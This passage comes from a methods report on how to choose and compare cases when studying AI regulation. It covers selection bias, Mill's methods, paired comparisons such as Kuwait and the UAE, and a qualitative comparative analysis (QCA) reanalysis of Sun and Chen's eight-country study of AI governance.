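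Collier and Mahoney object to all three tests. Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia, so she expected a different pattern in Latin America. On labour repression, they note that studying only fast-growing countries should weaken a relationship, as in the strictness example, whereas Geddes found a stronger one in East Asia. They suspect that her sample of advanced countries left out relevant cases. They also think she misread Chile and Argentina, where powerful labour movements had helped cause the crises that slowed growth. With these corrections they expect a substantial positive correlation, though they don't calculate it. Hirschman had said that the opposite reading of Chile was possible, in a sentence that Geddes left out of her quotation.

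These objections weaken the examples more than the warning, which the 20 invented jurisdictions are enough to establish. But Collier and Mahoney also think critics have overstated the warning. King and colleagues wrote that if the outcome doesn't vary within a study, the study can teach "nothing whatsoever" about the outcome's causes. Collier and Mahoney answer that such a study can rule out some candidate causes and suggest new ones. They add that when little is known about an outcome, studying one or two examples closely may be more useful than a shallow comparison of many.

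Collier and Mahoney also warn that widening a comparison has a drawback, because causes may work differently in the added cases. Adding a government with no AI companies and no regulator does little to explain why the EU passed the AI Act. They advise asking which contrast makes the outcome interesting. For horizontal AI laws, the most useful contrast is probably with governments that seriously considered one and didn't pass it.

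### When positive cases are enough

Looking only at places where the outcome happened is the right design for testing whether a condition is necessary. Dion (2011) defends this design in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article. If an incident is necessary for an AI law, every AI law must follow an incident. Jurisdictions that had an incident and passed no law don't count against the claim, because a necessary condition only makes the outcome possible. In the invented set of 20, the ten laws alone are enough to refute the claim, since two of them followed no incident.

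Dion also calculates how much a run of confirming cases should raise someone's confidence. Start from even odds between two hypotheses. Under one, the condition is necessary, so it appears in every positive case. Under the other it isn't necessary, and it appears in a positive case with probability q. If all of n positive cases have the condition, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the condition is necessary = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

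With five cases, this is 1/(1 + 0.031), or 97%, if q = 0.5. If q = 0.9, it is 1/(1 + 0.59), or 63%, only somewhat better than the 50% at the start.

| How often the condition would appear anyway (q) | Probability after five confirming cases | Cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 75% | 81% | 11 |
| 90% | 63% | 28 |

(Dion's own table gives 29 in the last row.) A common condition raises the number of cases needed more than a sceptical starting point does. A researcher who starts with only a 10% belief that the condition is necessary needs eight cases when q is 0.5, while an open-minded researcher needs 28 when q is 0.9. If "necessary" means only that the condition is present 95% of the time, Dion's figure for q = 0.9 rises to 52.

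This design fits the claim that a country must have a data-protection law before it can pass a horizontal AI law. The claim is plausible because AI rules often build on data-protection concepts and regulators. Suppose a researcher finds five horizontal AI laws, each preceded by a data-protection law. The strength of this evidence depends on how many countries have data-protection laws anyway, and most do. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 by March 2025. Simpson, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, reports such laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, or about 75%.

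If 75% of jurisdictions have a data-protection law, the five cases raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 81%. But the 240 jurisdictions include many small or poor ones that are unlikely to pass a horizontal AI law soon, whatever their data-protection rules. The share with a data-protection law is probably higher among governments with the staff and money to write an AI law. If it is 90%, the five cases raise the probability only to 63%. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't help a forecaster much, because it would rule out only the quarter of jurisdictions without a data-protection law and wouldn't help predict which of the other 179 will act.

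How the researcher found the five laws also matters. Dion recommends drawing positive cases at random and warns against finding them through reading about the condition. Someone who learns of AI laws from data-protection lawyers will tend to hear about countries that have data-protection laws, and could easily miss the one exception that would refute the claim. Loose definitions cause a similar problem. Dion notes that the hardest challenge for Skocpol's theory to answer is the suspicion that a brief look would turn up a state crisis anywhere. The same suspicion applies to "AI incidents", especially if researchers look harder for them in countries that passed a law.

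### Which selection rules do best

Most claims about AI regulation are about effects rather than necessary conditions. In *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research* (2019), Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer tested 11 rules for choosing two cases to estimate an effect. They simulated data in which an outcome depends on a cause, one other factor (a confounder) and chance, and in which the true effect of the cause is 1. For each rule, they picked two cases from a pool and divided the difference in the outcome by the difference in the cause to estimate the effect. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured the typical error, giving extra weight to large errors.

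| Rule for choosing the two cases | Error, pool of 20 | Error, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause differs most, confounder differs least | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Cause differs most | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Outcome and cause both differ most | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Random | 9.1 | 17.3 |
| Confounder differs least | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Outcome differs most | 65.1 | 12.8 |

A few absurd estimates dominate the largest average errors, so the size of those errors shouldn't be taken literally. Two cases chosen for their outcomes can hardly differ in the cause, and dividing by that small difference produces a huge estimate. This is probably why random choice looks worse with a larger pool. The ranking of the best selection methods is more reliable, and it held when Plümper and colleagues varied the strength of the effect and how closely the cause and the confounder were related.

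Under the best rule, a researcher studying how AI laws affect patenting would choose one jurisdiction with a strict law and one with none, as similar as possible in wealth and technology sector size, without looking at their patents first. (The next section covers such matched pairs.) The usual comparison between Europe and the United States is closer to the third row, because people often choose it for differences in both how strictly the two regulate and how well their AI companies have done. Choosing on the outcome as well as the cause made the error about five times as large as choosing on the cause alone.

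With a pool of 20 cases, even the best rule was off by about half of the true effect. For the better rules, errors roughly doubled when the outcome was a yes or no, such as "passed an AI law", instead of a matter of degree. To use the rules, a researcher must also already know the cause and the confounder for every case in the pool, which for AI law would take a lot of coding before the comparison.

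Random choice works well in large surveys, but Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, show why it is unreliable with a handful of cases. They drew 500 random samples of five from a population whose average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample averages were correct on average, but each typically missed by about 0.13, compared with about 0.009 for samples of 1,000. A researcher has only one sample, so these errors don't average out as they did across the 500.

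Seawright and Gerring instead describe seven types of case that a researcher can choose on purpose. The examples below are about AI governance, and some assume that richer jurisdictions generally have stricter AI rules.

| Type | How to choose it | What it is good for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Fits the general pattern closely | Checking how the cause works | A rich jurisdiction with strict rules |
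| Diverse | Two or more cases that cover the range | Seeing the full variety | One with a horizontal law, one with sector rules, one with only guidance |
| Extreme | Unusually high or low on one feature | Looking for possible causes or effects | The EU, for binding AI rules |
| Deviant | Fits the general pattern badly | Finding a missing cause | A rich jurisdiction with no AI rules |
| Influential | Would change the overall result if removed | Checking whether one case drives the result | The EU, in a sample of five |
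| Most similar | Alike except in the supposed cause | Testing the cause | Two neighbours, one with an AI law |
| Most different | Unlike except in the cause and the outcome | Ruling out other necessary causes | A large rich country and a small poor one that both passed an AI law after a scandal |

Whether a jurisdiction is a good choice depends on the purpose of the study. The EU is an obvious place to look for ideas about what binding AI rules do, but it is a poor guide to what most governments will do, because few resemble it. Seawright and Gerring accept extreme cases as long as the researcher keeps comparing them with the wider population and doesn't treat them as representative. They also regard time, money, expertise and access as legitimate reasons to choose a case. Someone who reads Portuguese may sensibly study Brazil, but should then work out how Brazil differs from the other countries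 the conclusion is about.

### Why the same few jurisdictions keep appearing

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) compares the EU, China and the United States, and *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) adds the United Kingdom. According to Schwab and colleagues, comparative surveys generally cover either whole regions or the great powers. Jurisdictions like these four are reasonable choices because they have large markets or important AI companies, their documents are easy to find, and what they do affects everyone else.

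The EU, the United States and China are not a representative sample of governments, because their size and visibility are related to the outcomes that researchers want to explain. The EU attracts attention partly because it passed the AI Act, so including it for that reason is selection on the outcome. The United States and China are studied mainly because of their AI industries. Choosing them for this reason doesn't bias the result in the same way, but a study in which every jurisdiction has a huge market can't show how a huge market affects AI law.

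Chun and colleagues find that each of their three systems reflects distinct cultural, political and economic perspectives. This may well be right, but their choice of cases made the finding likely. Collier and Mahoney make the same criticism of Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), which studied ten successful trading nations and concluded that each one's problems were unique. The study could not easily show what makes a whole economy competitive, because all ten countries were already competitive or rapidly becoming so.

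Some recent studies choose jurisdictions for variety instead. Prabhakar and colleagues started from an inventory of thirteen jurisdictions and picked eight that differ in technical capacity and in how they govern, a diverse sample in Seawright and Gerring's terms. This is a sensible way to test whether a scoring method works for different systems, but it doesn't show how common each system is.

Drawing cases from international agreements creates the same problem. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American and the rest were high-income members of the OECD. None were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. A researcher who used the negotiators to represent governments interested in AI rules would leave out most of the world's population.

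Failed bills also tend to be left out of comparisons. Chun and colleagues described California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, as pending. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill is still well known because California is home to so many AI companies, but there may be almost nothing in English about a failed bill in a smaller place.

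Leaving out failed bills can hide the effect of whatever stopped them. Suppose 30 governments each draft a horizontal AI law and industry opposes 15 of the drafts. Three of the opposed drafts pass, as do nine of the other 15. If the two groups were otherwise alike, industry opposition has cut the success rate from 60% to 20%. But a researcher who studies only the 12 laws that passed will find three that passed despite opposition and none that opposition stopped, and might reasonably conclude that lobbying doesn't work. Finding the true rates requires a list of the abandoned bills.

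Governments that never drafted anything are even harder to include, because inaction produces no document and has no date. Antoine and Chalmers's map of national AI strategies, for example, covers only the 56 countries in their database with a flagship strategy. Those are the right countries for studying what strategies contain, but a study of what makes governments act on AI at all must also include governments that did nothing. Without them, nobody can tell whether the supposed cause was just as common where governments didn't act.

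## Comparing two or three jurisdictions with each other

In Plümper and colleagues' simulations, the best way to choose two cases was to pick ones that differed in the supposed cause and little else. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning behind this rule in *A System of Logic* (1843), which describes several ways to find a cause by comparing cases. Political scientists adopted two of them, and *Rethinking Comparison* (Simmons, Smith and Schwartz, 2018) cites an estimate that nearly all graduate courses on comparative politics start with these two.

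The *method of difference* compares a case where the outcome occurred with one where it didn't. If the two are alike in every circumstance but one, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. The *method of agreement* compares cases where the outcome did occur. If they have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. (Mill allowed that it could also be the effect.)

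A researcher could try both methods on three Asian countries. *Global AI Governance Frameworks* (aisafetyhk) reports that South Korea and Vietnam are moving towards harder AI rules, while Japan relies on principles and guidance. Here are four features that might explain the difference.

| | South Korea | Japan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competitive elections | Yes | Yes | No |
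| Directly elected president | Yes | No | No |
| Large electronics industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Outcome: harder AI rules** | Yes | No | Yes |

South Korea and Japan have different outcomes and differ in only one feature, so by the method of difference, the cause is the directly elected president. But Vietnam is adopting harder rules without a directly elected president. South Korea and Vietnam have the same outcome and share only one feature, so by the method of agreement, the cause is the large electronics industry. But Japan also has a large electronics industry, without harder rules.

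One possible explanation is that the table leaves out hundreds of features, and the real cause may be one of them. Another is that South Korea and Vietnam are adopting harder rules for different reasons. Mill set out his methods on the simplifying assumption that each effect has a single cause, but he didn't think this was true of politics and history. He wrote that plurality of causes exists there "in almost boundless excess".

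The method of agreement is better at ruling out causes. Vietnam alone refutes the claim that only rich democracies adopt hard AI rules. Gisselquist (2014), in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, defends the method partly for this reason, but warns that some pairs reveal little. If two similar countries have the same outcome, any of their shared features could be responsible. If two very different countries have different outcomes, any of their differences could be responsible. This is the usual problem with comparing the EU and China.

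### Most-similar and most-different designs

Political scientists usually call a comparison based on the method of difference a *most-similar* design, because the cases should be alike in everything except the cause and the outcome. They call one based on the method of agreement a *most-different* design, so the names are easy to mix up.

South Korea and Japan are a plausible most-similar pair for studying the effects of binding AI duties. Both are rich democracies with large technology companies, but only South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute backed by fines. If AI patenting slowed there and not in Japan, a researcher might blame the statute. But South Korea also depends much more on exports of memory chips, and a bad year for those exports could slow patenting too. Gisselquist explains that Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune, who developed the two designs in 1970, argued that even carefully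 matched countries differ in too many ways for a researcher to single out one cause.

Przeworski and Teune preferred a most-different design that looks at people or organisations inside each country. For example, a researcher could survey AI companies in South Korea and Vietnam and ask whether they had dropped a feature because of new rules. If small companies had done so more often than large ones in both countries, the explanation probably doesn't depend on national income or the type of government. This design largely avoids the shortage of cases, because each country may have hundreds of companies. But it answers questions about companies, so a researcher who wants to know whether the rules slowed a country's whole AI industry still has only two cases.

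### Seawright's objection

Seawright, in *Beyond Mill* (2018), argues that comparing a few cases is a very weak way to show an effect, however well the researcher matches them. Call the country with an AI law case 1 and the country without one case 2. Y is the outcome, such as growth in AI patents. T (for "treatment") marks the outcome with the law, and C (for "control") marks the outcome without it. The law's effect in case 1 is

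Y₁,T − Y₁,C

Y₁,C is the unobservable counterfactual, so the researcher uses country 2 as a stand-in and calculates

Y₁,T − Y₂,C

These are equal only if Y₂,C = Y₁,C, meaning that the two countries would have had exactly the same patent growth if neither had a law. In general,

observed difference = effect + (Y₁,C − Y₂,C)

Suppose AI patents in country 1 would have grown by 20% without the law but grow by 18% with it. The law's true effect is then −2 percentage points.

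| Growth in country 2 (no law) | Observed difference | What the researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | +1 | The law helped slightly |
| 20% | −2 | The law did a little harm (correct) |
| 23% | −5 | The law did two and a half times as much harm as it really did |

A three-point gap in growth rates is enough to reverse the sign of the answer, even when both countries are growing at around 20% and most people would call them well matched.

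King and colleagues' unit homogeneity is a similar assumption, but Seawright stresses how strict it becomes with only two cases. A regression on many countries can tolerate random errors in the patent counts because they tend to average out. In a pair, a three-point counting error in either country shifts the estimated effect by three points. Even a perfect match gives only the law's effect in country 1, which could differ from its effect in country 2.

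### Four ways to justify a paired comparison

Seawright considers four assumptions that might make the comparison valid. One is that the differences between countries balance out within each group. Experiments rely on this assumption because the group averages are nearly equal when enough people are assigned at random.

With one country in each group, other differences between the countries can't average out. The table below continues the example, with a true effect of −2 points. It assumes that growth without a law follows a bell curve across countries, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that this growth is unrelated to whether a country has a law.

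| Countries with a law | Countries without | Typical error in the estimated effect | Chance that the law appears to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 points | 32% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 points | 29% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 points | 15% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.6 points | 0.04% |

Adding a third country helps little. Real comparisons are probably worse, because countries that pass AI laws differ systematically from those that don't.

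Another possible assumption is that the differences cancel out within each country. For example, country 1 might have a subsidy that adds three points to patent growth and a shortage of engineers that subtracts three, which together would not distort the comparison. But a country's peculiarities can just as easily add up. To check whether they cancel, a researcher would have to know the effect of each one, and would then have little need for the comparison.

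Researchers most often argue, usually informally, that the remaining differences are too small to matter. Whether a difference is that small depends on the size of the effect. The three-point gap ruins the estimate of a two-point effect but would matter little for a 30-point effect. So the argument persuades only readers who already believe that the law has a large effect compared with everything else, which Seawright calls uncomfortably close to circular.

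He illustrates the problem with two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard Jr. Koch was more open about his political views, perhaps because Menard owns a chain of home improvement shops and could lose customers, while much of Koch's money came from selling to other industries. But Koch also came from a richer family, lived in Manhattan and gave heavily to the arts, and any of these might have affected how open he was. Even identical twins living in the same building would have somewhat different friends and information. A researcher who can't isolate a cause by comparing two people this similar is unlikely to do so by comparing two countries.

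The charge of circularity seems slightly too strong, because a researcher can sometimes get outside evidence about how much the differences between countries matter. If patent growth in rich countries without AI laws almost never differs by more than 5 points, such differences are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between two of them after one passes a law. The law is a plausible cause, although another large shock in the same year could also have produced the gap. But this evidence comes from other countries, so the conclusion no longer rests on the pair alone. Most AI laws are also unlikely to have an effect anywhere near 40 points.

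The last possible assumption is that the two cases are alike in everything that affects the outcome except the supposed cause. Chemists can come close to this with two samples from the same bottle, but nobody can with two countries.

### Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates

In *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape*, Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret (2025) asked why the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has turned AI pilots into hundreds of working government services while Kuwait has mostly stayed at the pilot stage. (The GCC is the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab states, and NPM is "new public management", a style of government that relies on targets and contracts.) They analysed 62 public documents, interviewed 39 people and studied two Emirati projects in detail. They call the design a mix of most-similar and most-different, but it is mainly most-similar because it compares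 two similar countries with different outcomes.

They attribute the difference to four things:

- The UAE concentrates authority over AI, while several Kuwaiti bodies can each block a project.
- Emirati agencies face fines for missing data-sharing deadlines, while Kuwaiti ones get letters of concern.
- Emirati officials promote AI optimistically, while Kuwaiti officials prefer to "test before trust".
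- Emirati agencies can reinvest what they save, while unspent Kuwaiti AI budgets lapse at the end of the year.

| | UAE | Kuwait | Held constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas wealth | High | High | Roughly |
| Broadband access | High | High | Roughly |
| Population | Small | Small | Roughly |
| Structure of the state | Federal | Unitary | No |
| Legislature | Advisory council | Elected parliament | No |
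| First national AI strategy | 2018 | 2024 | No |
| AI-specific documents and decrees | 15 | 1 | No |
| Data-protection rules | General law (2021) | Telecoms and IT only (2024) | No |
| AI projects available to study | Established services | Early pilots | No |
| People interviewed | 19 senior experts and scholars | 20 people, from civil servants to entrepreneurs and activists | No |

Even the similarities are approximate, as the UAE has about twice Kuwait's population. The most serious difference may be that the UAE adopted its strategy six years earlier. By 2025 it had been working from a strategy for about seven years and Kuwait for about one. If both had added services at the same yearly rate after adopting their strategies, the UAE would have added about seven times as many, regardless of its rules. But Kuwait's divided authority may have delayed its strategy, in which case the delay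 is part of the effect that Albous and colleagues want to measure. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities.

Comparing the two countries also can't separate the four explanations. All four favour the UAE, so any one of them, or any combination, could account for the outcome, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 explanations that fit equally well. Albous and colleagues describe the four as mutually reinforcing, which may be true, but a comparison of two countries can't show it.

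One of the supposed causes also changed during the period studied. Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended it for up to four years. The interviews began that August. A study that treats parliamentary scrutiny as a fixed feature of Kuwait between 2018 and 2025 therefore combines two political systems.

Albous and colleagues conclude that the coherence of a state's rules, "not wealth", determines how much public value it gets from AI. Their design can't support the claim about wealth. Both states they compare are rich, so wealth is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but it could still be necessary for what the UAE did. Testing that would require a poor state with similarly coherent rules.

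The evidence from inside each country is more convincing. A senior Kuwaiti official said that three bodies could each veto the use of a dataset, which meant "three signatures, three calendars". Nine Kuwaiti interviewees described accounting rules that treat rented computing power as a long-term asset, so money for it can't be moved to other uses during the year. These accounts show specific ways that projects stall, and they are informative even without a comparison to the UAE. However, interviewees may be loyal to their organisations, and the two groups had different backgrounds. Albous and colleagues acknowledge that two countries are a poor basis for generalising about the region, but they also recommend using their four explanations as a diagnostic for other resource-rich states.

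### Slater and Ziblatt's defence

The political scientists Dan Slater and Daniel Ziblatt defended this kind of research in *The Enduring Indispensability of the Controlled Comparison* (2013). A controlled comparison uses cases chosen to hold rival explanations constant. They argue that studying only two cases lets a researcher describe each in depth and, in practice, control the relevant variables better than when comparing more cases. They also argue that controlled comparison helps extend a finding from one country to others. On their account, an argument has external validity (it holds beyond the cases studied) if the researcher states it in general terms and it sheds "explanatory light" on cases outside the original sample.

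A researcher applying this to the Gulf would restate the Kuwaiti finding as "states with many veto points struggle to move AI projects past the pilot stage" and then test it in, say, Brazil. If Brazilian projects stall for the same reason, the argument gains external validity.

Seawright accepts that researchers often use comparison this way and that their colleagues often find the results persuasive, but he doesn't think it amounts to external validity. Researchers rarely draw their cases at random, and they have too few to generalise statistically. "Explanatory light" could also mean several things, such as a detailed theory, a matching pattern or proof that the same steps occurred. Even when the same steps occur in two countries, the effects may differ greatly in size. For example, veto points might delay a Kuwaiti project by three years and a Brazilian one by three weeks.

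His more basic reply is that a correct explanation of one case stays correct whatever happens elsewhere. Whether veto points stalled Kuwait's projects doesn't depend on whether projects in Brazil succeed or stall. He is right about explaining Kuwait, but Slater and Ziblatt's test still matters to anyone who wants to apply the finding to another country, because it at least requires looking at a second country.

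### What comparison is still good for

Seawright wants researchers to keep comparing cases, but for three other purposes.

Comparing two or three jurisdictions can sharpen concepts and measurements. Both China and the UK have algorithm registers, and a dataset might record both countries simply as having one. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) compares the registers and finds that they serve different purposes. Chinese companies must register certain public-facing services before releasing them, and the state can keep a service off the market. British central government bodies publish information about the algorithms they use, and no regulator has to approve them. A general claim about what algorithm registers do would therefore treat a licensing system for companies and a disclosure scheme for government as the same kind of policy.

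"Risk-based regulation" has a similar problem. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the EU, the United States and China have all made sorting AI by risk a core part of how they govern it. Their political systems are different enough to suit the method of agreement, but the three may share little more than the word "risk". The EU defines risk tiers in law, American states focus on harms such as discrimination in hiring and housing, and China concentrates on things like deepfakes and human-like AI.

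A comparison of legal definitions can go wrong if it uses a draft instead of the adopted text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) puts the EU, South Korean and Japanese AI laws side by side, but the definition of AI it gives for the EU is from the 2021 proposal. Lawmakers replaced that definition before they adopted the Act.

Comparisons meant to improve concepts don't need well-matched cases. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Read on neighbourhood organisations in China and Taiwan, whose political systems are too different for a controlled comparison. Residents nevertheless saw the organisations in broadly similar ways, which led Read to develop a new concept covering both.

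Seawright's next use for comparison is to find out where a cause can operate. He draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who thinks of causes as things with capacities that produce different results in different arrangements. A fine has the capacity to make an agency share its data, but it may have no effect if the agency can't pay or nobody collects. A researcher who had shown that fines worked in the UAE could look for the same capacity in Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Estonia. Finding it there would make the Emirati explanation more credible, because the explanation would then rely on a common capacity. Failing to find it elsewhere wouldn't refute the explanation, but would be a good reason not to expect fines to work in another country.

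Comparison can also help explain why the same cause has different effects in different places. Seawright's example is Ruth and David Collier's *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), a study of eight Latin American countries that all brought labour unions into the legal political system, with different results. The Colliers traced the differences to background conditions that led countries to bring the unions in differently. They worked out what had happened mainly by studying each country closely, and used the comparison to build a theory of why the effects varied.

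Non-binding AI rules would be a good subject for a study like this. In Schwab and colleagues' interviews, they seemed to have more influence in Japan than in Canada. If close study of each country confirmed the difference, the comparison would suggest explanations to test, such as that Japanese companies may depend more on the goodwill of their ministries.

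## When different causes lead to the same outcome

A researcher using Mill's method of agreement discards any condition that is missing from a case where the outcome occurred. When different causes or combinations of causes lead to the same outcome (equifinality), this can rule out a real cause. For example, a condition that Vietnam lacks may still have caused South Korea's harder AI rules.

Suppose a government passes an AI law if it depends heavily on trade with the EU, or if it has both an AI scandal and a digital regulator with the staff to draft a law. Five invented jurisdictions follow this rule.

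| | AI scandal | Depends on EU trade | Digital regulator | Passed an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| G | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| I | Yes | No | No | No |
| J | No | No | Yes | No |

Elimination rules out all three conditions as necessary. G and H passed a law without a scandal, F passed one without depending on EU trade, and H passed one without a regulator. A researcher left with no candidates might start looking for something else that F, G and H share, such as a coastline. A scandal isn't sufficient either, because jurisdiction I had one and passed nothing. Yet without its scandal, F would have been in the same position as J and would have passed no law.

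### How QCA works

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to handle outcomes like this. A researcher using QCA looks for combinations of conditions, often called recipes, and accepts that one outcome may have several. A defence of the method, *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014), names the discovery of alternative pathways as one of two new kinds of knowledge it offers. (The other is a finer view of necessary and sufficient causes.)

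The researcher begins with a *truth table*, which has one row for every possible combination of conditions. Each extra yes/no condition doubles the number of rows, so three conditions make 8 rows and six make 64. The five invented jurisdictions fill five of the eight rows.

Some rows may contain cases with different outcomes. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing*, a guide from a British education research centre, reproduces a truth table for 18 European countries where three of the six filled rows do. The usual advice is to go back to the cases and perhaps add a condition that separates them. This can uncover a real cause, but adding conditions until every contradiction disappears makes it more likely that the conditions fit the outcomes by chance.

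The next step is to simplify the rows. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference there and can be dropped. G and H both passed a law and differ only in whether they have a regulator, so their rows merge into the recipe "EU trade and no scandal". F keeps its full recipe, "scandal, regulator and no EU trade".

The recipes get shorter if the researcher also makes assumptions about the three empty rows. Two of these rows combine a scandal with dependence on EU trade. The researcher can reasonably assume that such a government would pass a law, because a scandal is unlikely to stop a government that would have acted anyway. The recipes then become "EU trade" and "scandal and regulator", which together are the rule that generated the data.

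Researchers can treat empty rows in three ways. The *complex* solution uses no assumptions about them. The *parsimonious* solution uses any assumption that shortens the recipes, however implausible. The *intermediate* solution uses only assumptions that fit existing theory. The choice can change the results a lot. In an example from the online guide *QCA extensions*, letting the software use the empty rows reduces three recipes of two or three conditions each to two recipes of one condition each.

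QCA recovered the right rule here, but it would also have found perfectly fitting recipes if the outcomes had been random. Each of the five jurisdictions has its own row in the truth table, so no two can contradict each other. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of which jurisdictions have a law, and QCA finds recipes that fit every case in the 31 patterns with at least one law. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the recipes are right when every case has its own row.

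### Fuzzy sets, consistency and coverage

Income and research strength are matters of degree, so many researchers use *fuzzy sets*, in which each country gets a membership score anywhere from 0 to 1. *Calibration* means turning raw data into these scores. The researcher usually picks one value that counts as fully in the set, one that counts as fully out, and a crossover point that scores 0.5. A country's score for a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of them. For example, a country that scores 0.9 for high income and 0.3 for strong research scores 0.3 for having both.

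Let X be each country's score in a recipe and Y its score in the outcome. Then

consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

where Σ means adding up over all the countries. Consistency measures how close the recipe comes to being sufficient. It is 1 if no country scores higher on the recipe than on the outcome, and it falls as countries have more of the recipe than of the outcome. Coverage measures how much of the outcome the recipe accounts for. With plain yes/no data, consistency is the share of cases with the recipe that have the outcome, and coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that have the recipe. (For necessary conditions the formulas swap, so dividing by ΣY gives consistency.)

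The researcher then sets a consistency threshold, often 0.80, and treats each row above it as leading to the outcome. This turns the fuzzy scores back into a yes or no before simplification begins, so a row at 0.81 can enter the final result while one at 0.79 can't.

### Sun and Chen's eight countries

*Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) uses fuzzy-set QCA to explain why some states centralise AI governance while others spread it among local governments, companies and other bodies. It compares eight countries on three conditions: income per person, AI research capacity and ethical risk.

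| | High income | Strong research | High ethical risk | Decentralised governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

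Their main finding is that high income combined with strong research capacity leads to decentralised governance. All eight countries score at least as high on income as on research, so each country's score for the combination is simply its research score. Going down the table, the consistency is

(0.88 + 0.80 + 0.54 + 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.02) / (0.98 + 0.80 + 0.54 + 0.32 + 0.52 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.05) = 2.91 / 3.38 = 0.86

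This matches the published figure, as does the coverage of 2.91/3.76 = 0.77. Singapore accounts for most of the shortfall in consistency, because it scores 0.52 on the recipe and only 0.18 on the outcome.

Sun and Chen also found two combinations of conditions that lead to centralised governance. Both include weak research capacity, one with high income and the other with high ethical risk. Sun and Chen conclude that income and research capacity matter more than ethical risk.

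Income adds nothing to the fit of the main recipe, since research capacity alone has the same consistency of 0.86. It stays in the recipe because some rows are empty: none of the eight countries combines low income with strong research capacity. If the software is allowed to assume that such a country would decentralise, it drops income, and the parsimonious solution is just "strong research capacity". Sun and Chen rely mainly on the intermediate solution, which keeps income. *Parsimony and Causality* argues that only the most parsimonious solution supports a causal reading, which would mean dropping income. Specialists still disagree about how to treat empty rows, and Cooper and Glaesser criticise a proposed reform of the standard procedure in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*.

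Sun and Chen also call high income a necessary condition for decentralised governance, with a consistency of 0.96. This is the common-condition problem that Dion described. Seven of the eight countries score above 0.5 for high income, so almost any outcome in this group would seem to require it. High income also has a consistency of 0.85 as a necessary condition for *centralised* governance.

### How fragile the result is

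The eight countries fill five of the eight rows. The consistency figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the article's published scores, most of which are rounded to two decimals.

| Row | Countries | Consistency with decentralised | Consistency with centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, strong research, high risk | United States, China | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| High income, strong research, low risk | Germany, Singapore | 0.82 | 0.67 |
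| High income, weak research, low risk | France, Russia | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| High income, weak research, high risk | Brazil | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Low income, weak research, high risk | India | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The main recipe depends on the row with Germany and Singapore. That row scores 0.82, so it passes Sun and Chen's threshold of 0.80 and merges with the row above it, which removes ethical risk from the recipe. At a threshold of 0.85 the row fails, and the only remaining recipe for decentralisation requires high income, strong research *and* high ethical risk. Sun and Chen got the same result when they raised the threshold to 0.85 as a robustness test, and they acknowledge that the main recipe isn't robust. The result also weakens their conclusion that ethical risk matters little.

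Removing Germany has a similar effect, lowering the row's consistency to about 0.75. Singapore would then be the only country in the row, and its governance is clearly on the centralised side. The consistency is still 0.75 because countries outside the row count in part. China is outside it, but its ethical risk score of 0.53 means it belongs to this low-risk row to a degree of 0.47, so its very high outcome score raises the row's consistency.

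Sun and Chen used a second test, called PRI, that should catch rows like this. When scores are near 0.5, a row can look consistent with both an outcome and its opposite, and PRI removes that overlap. The published scores give the row with Germany and Singapore a PRI of 0.64, just below Sun and Chen's stated cut-off of 0.65, so the row should have failed in the main analysis too.

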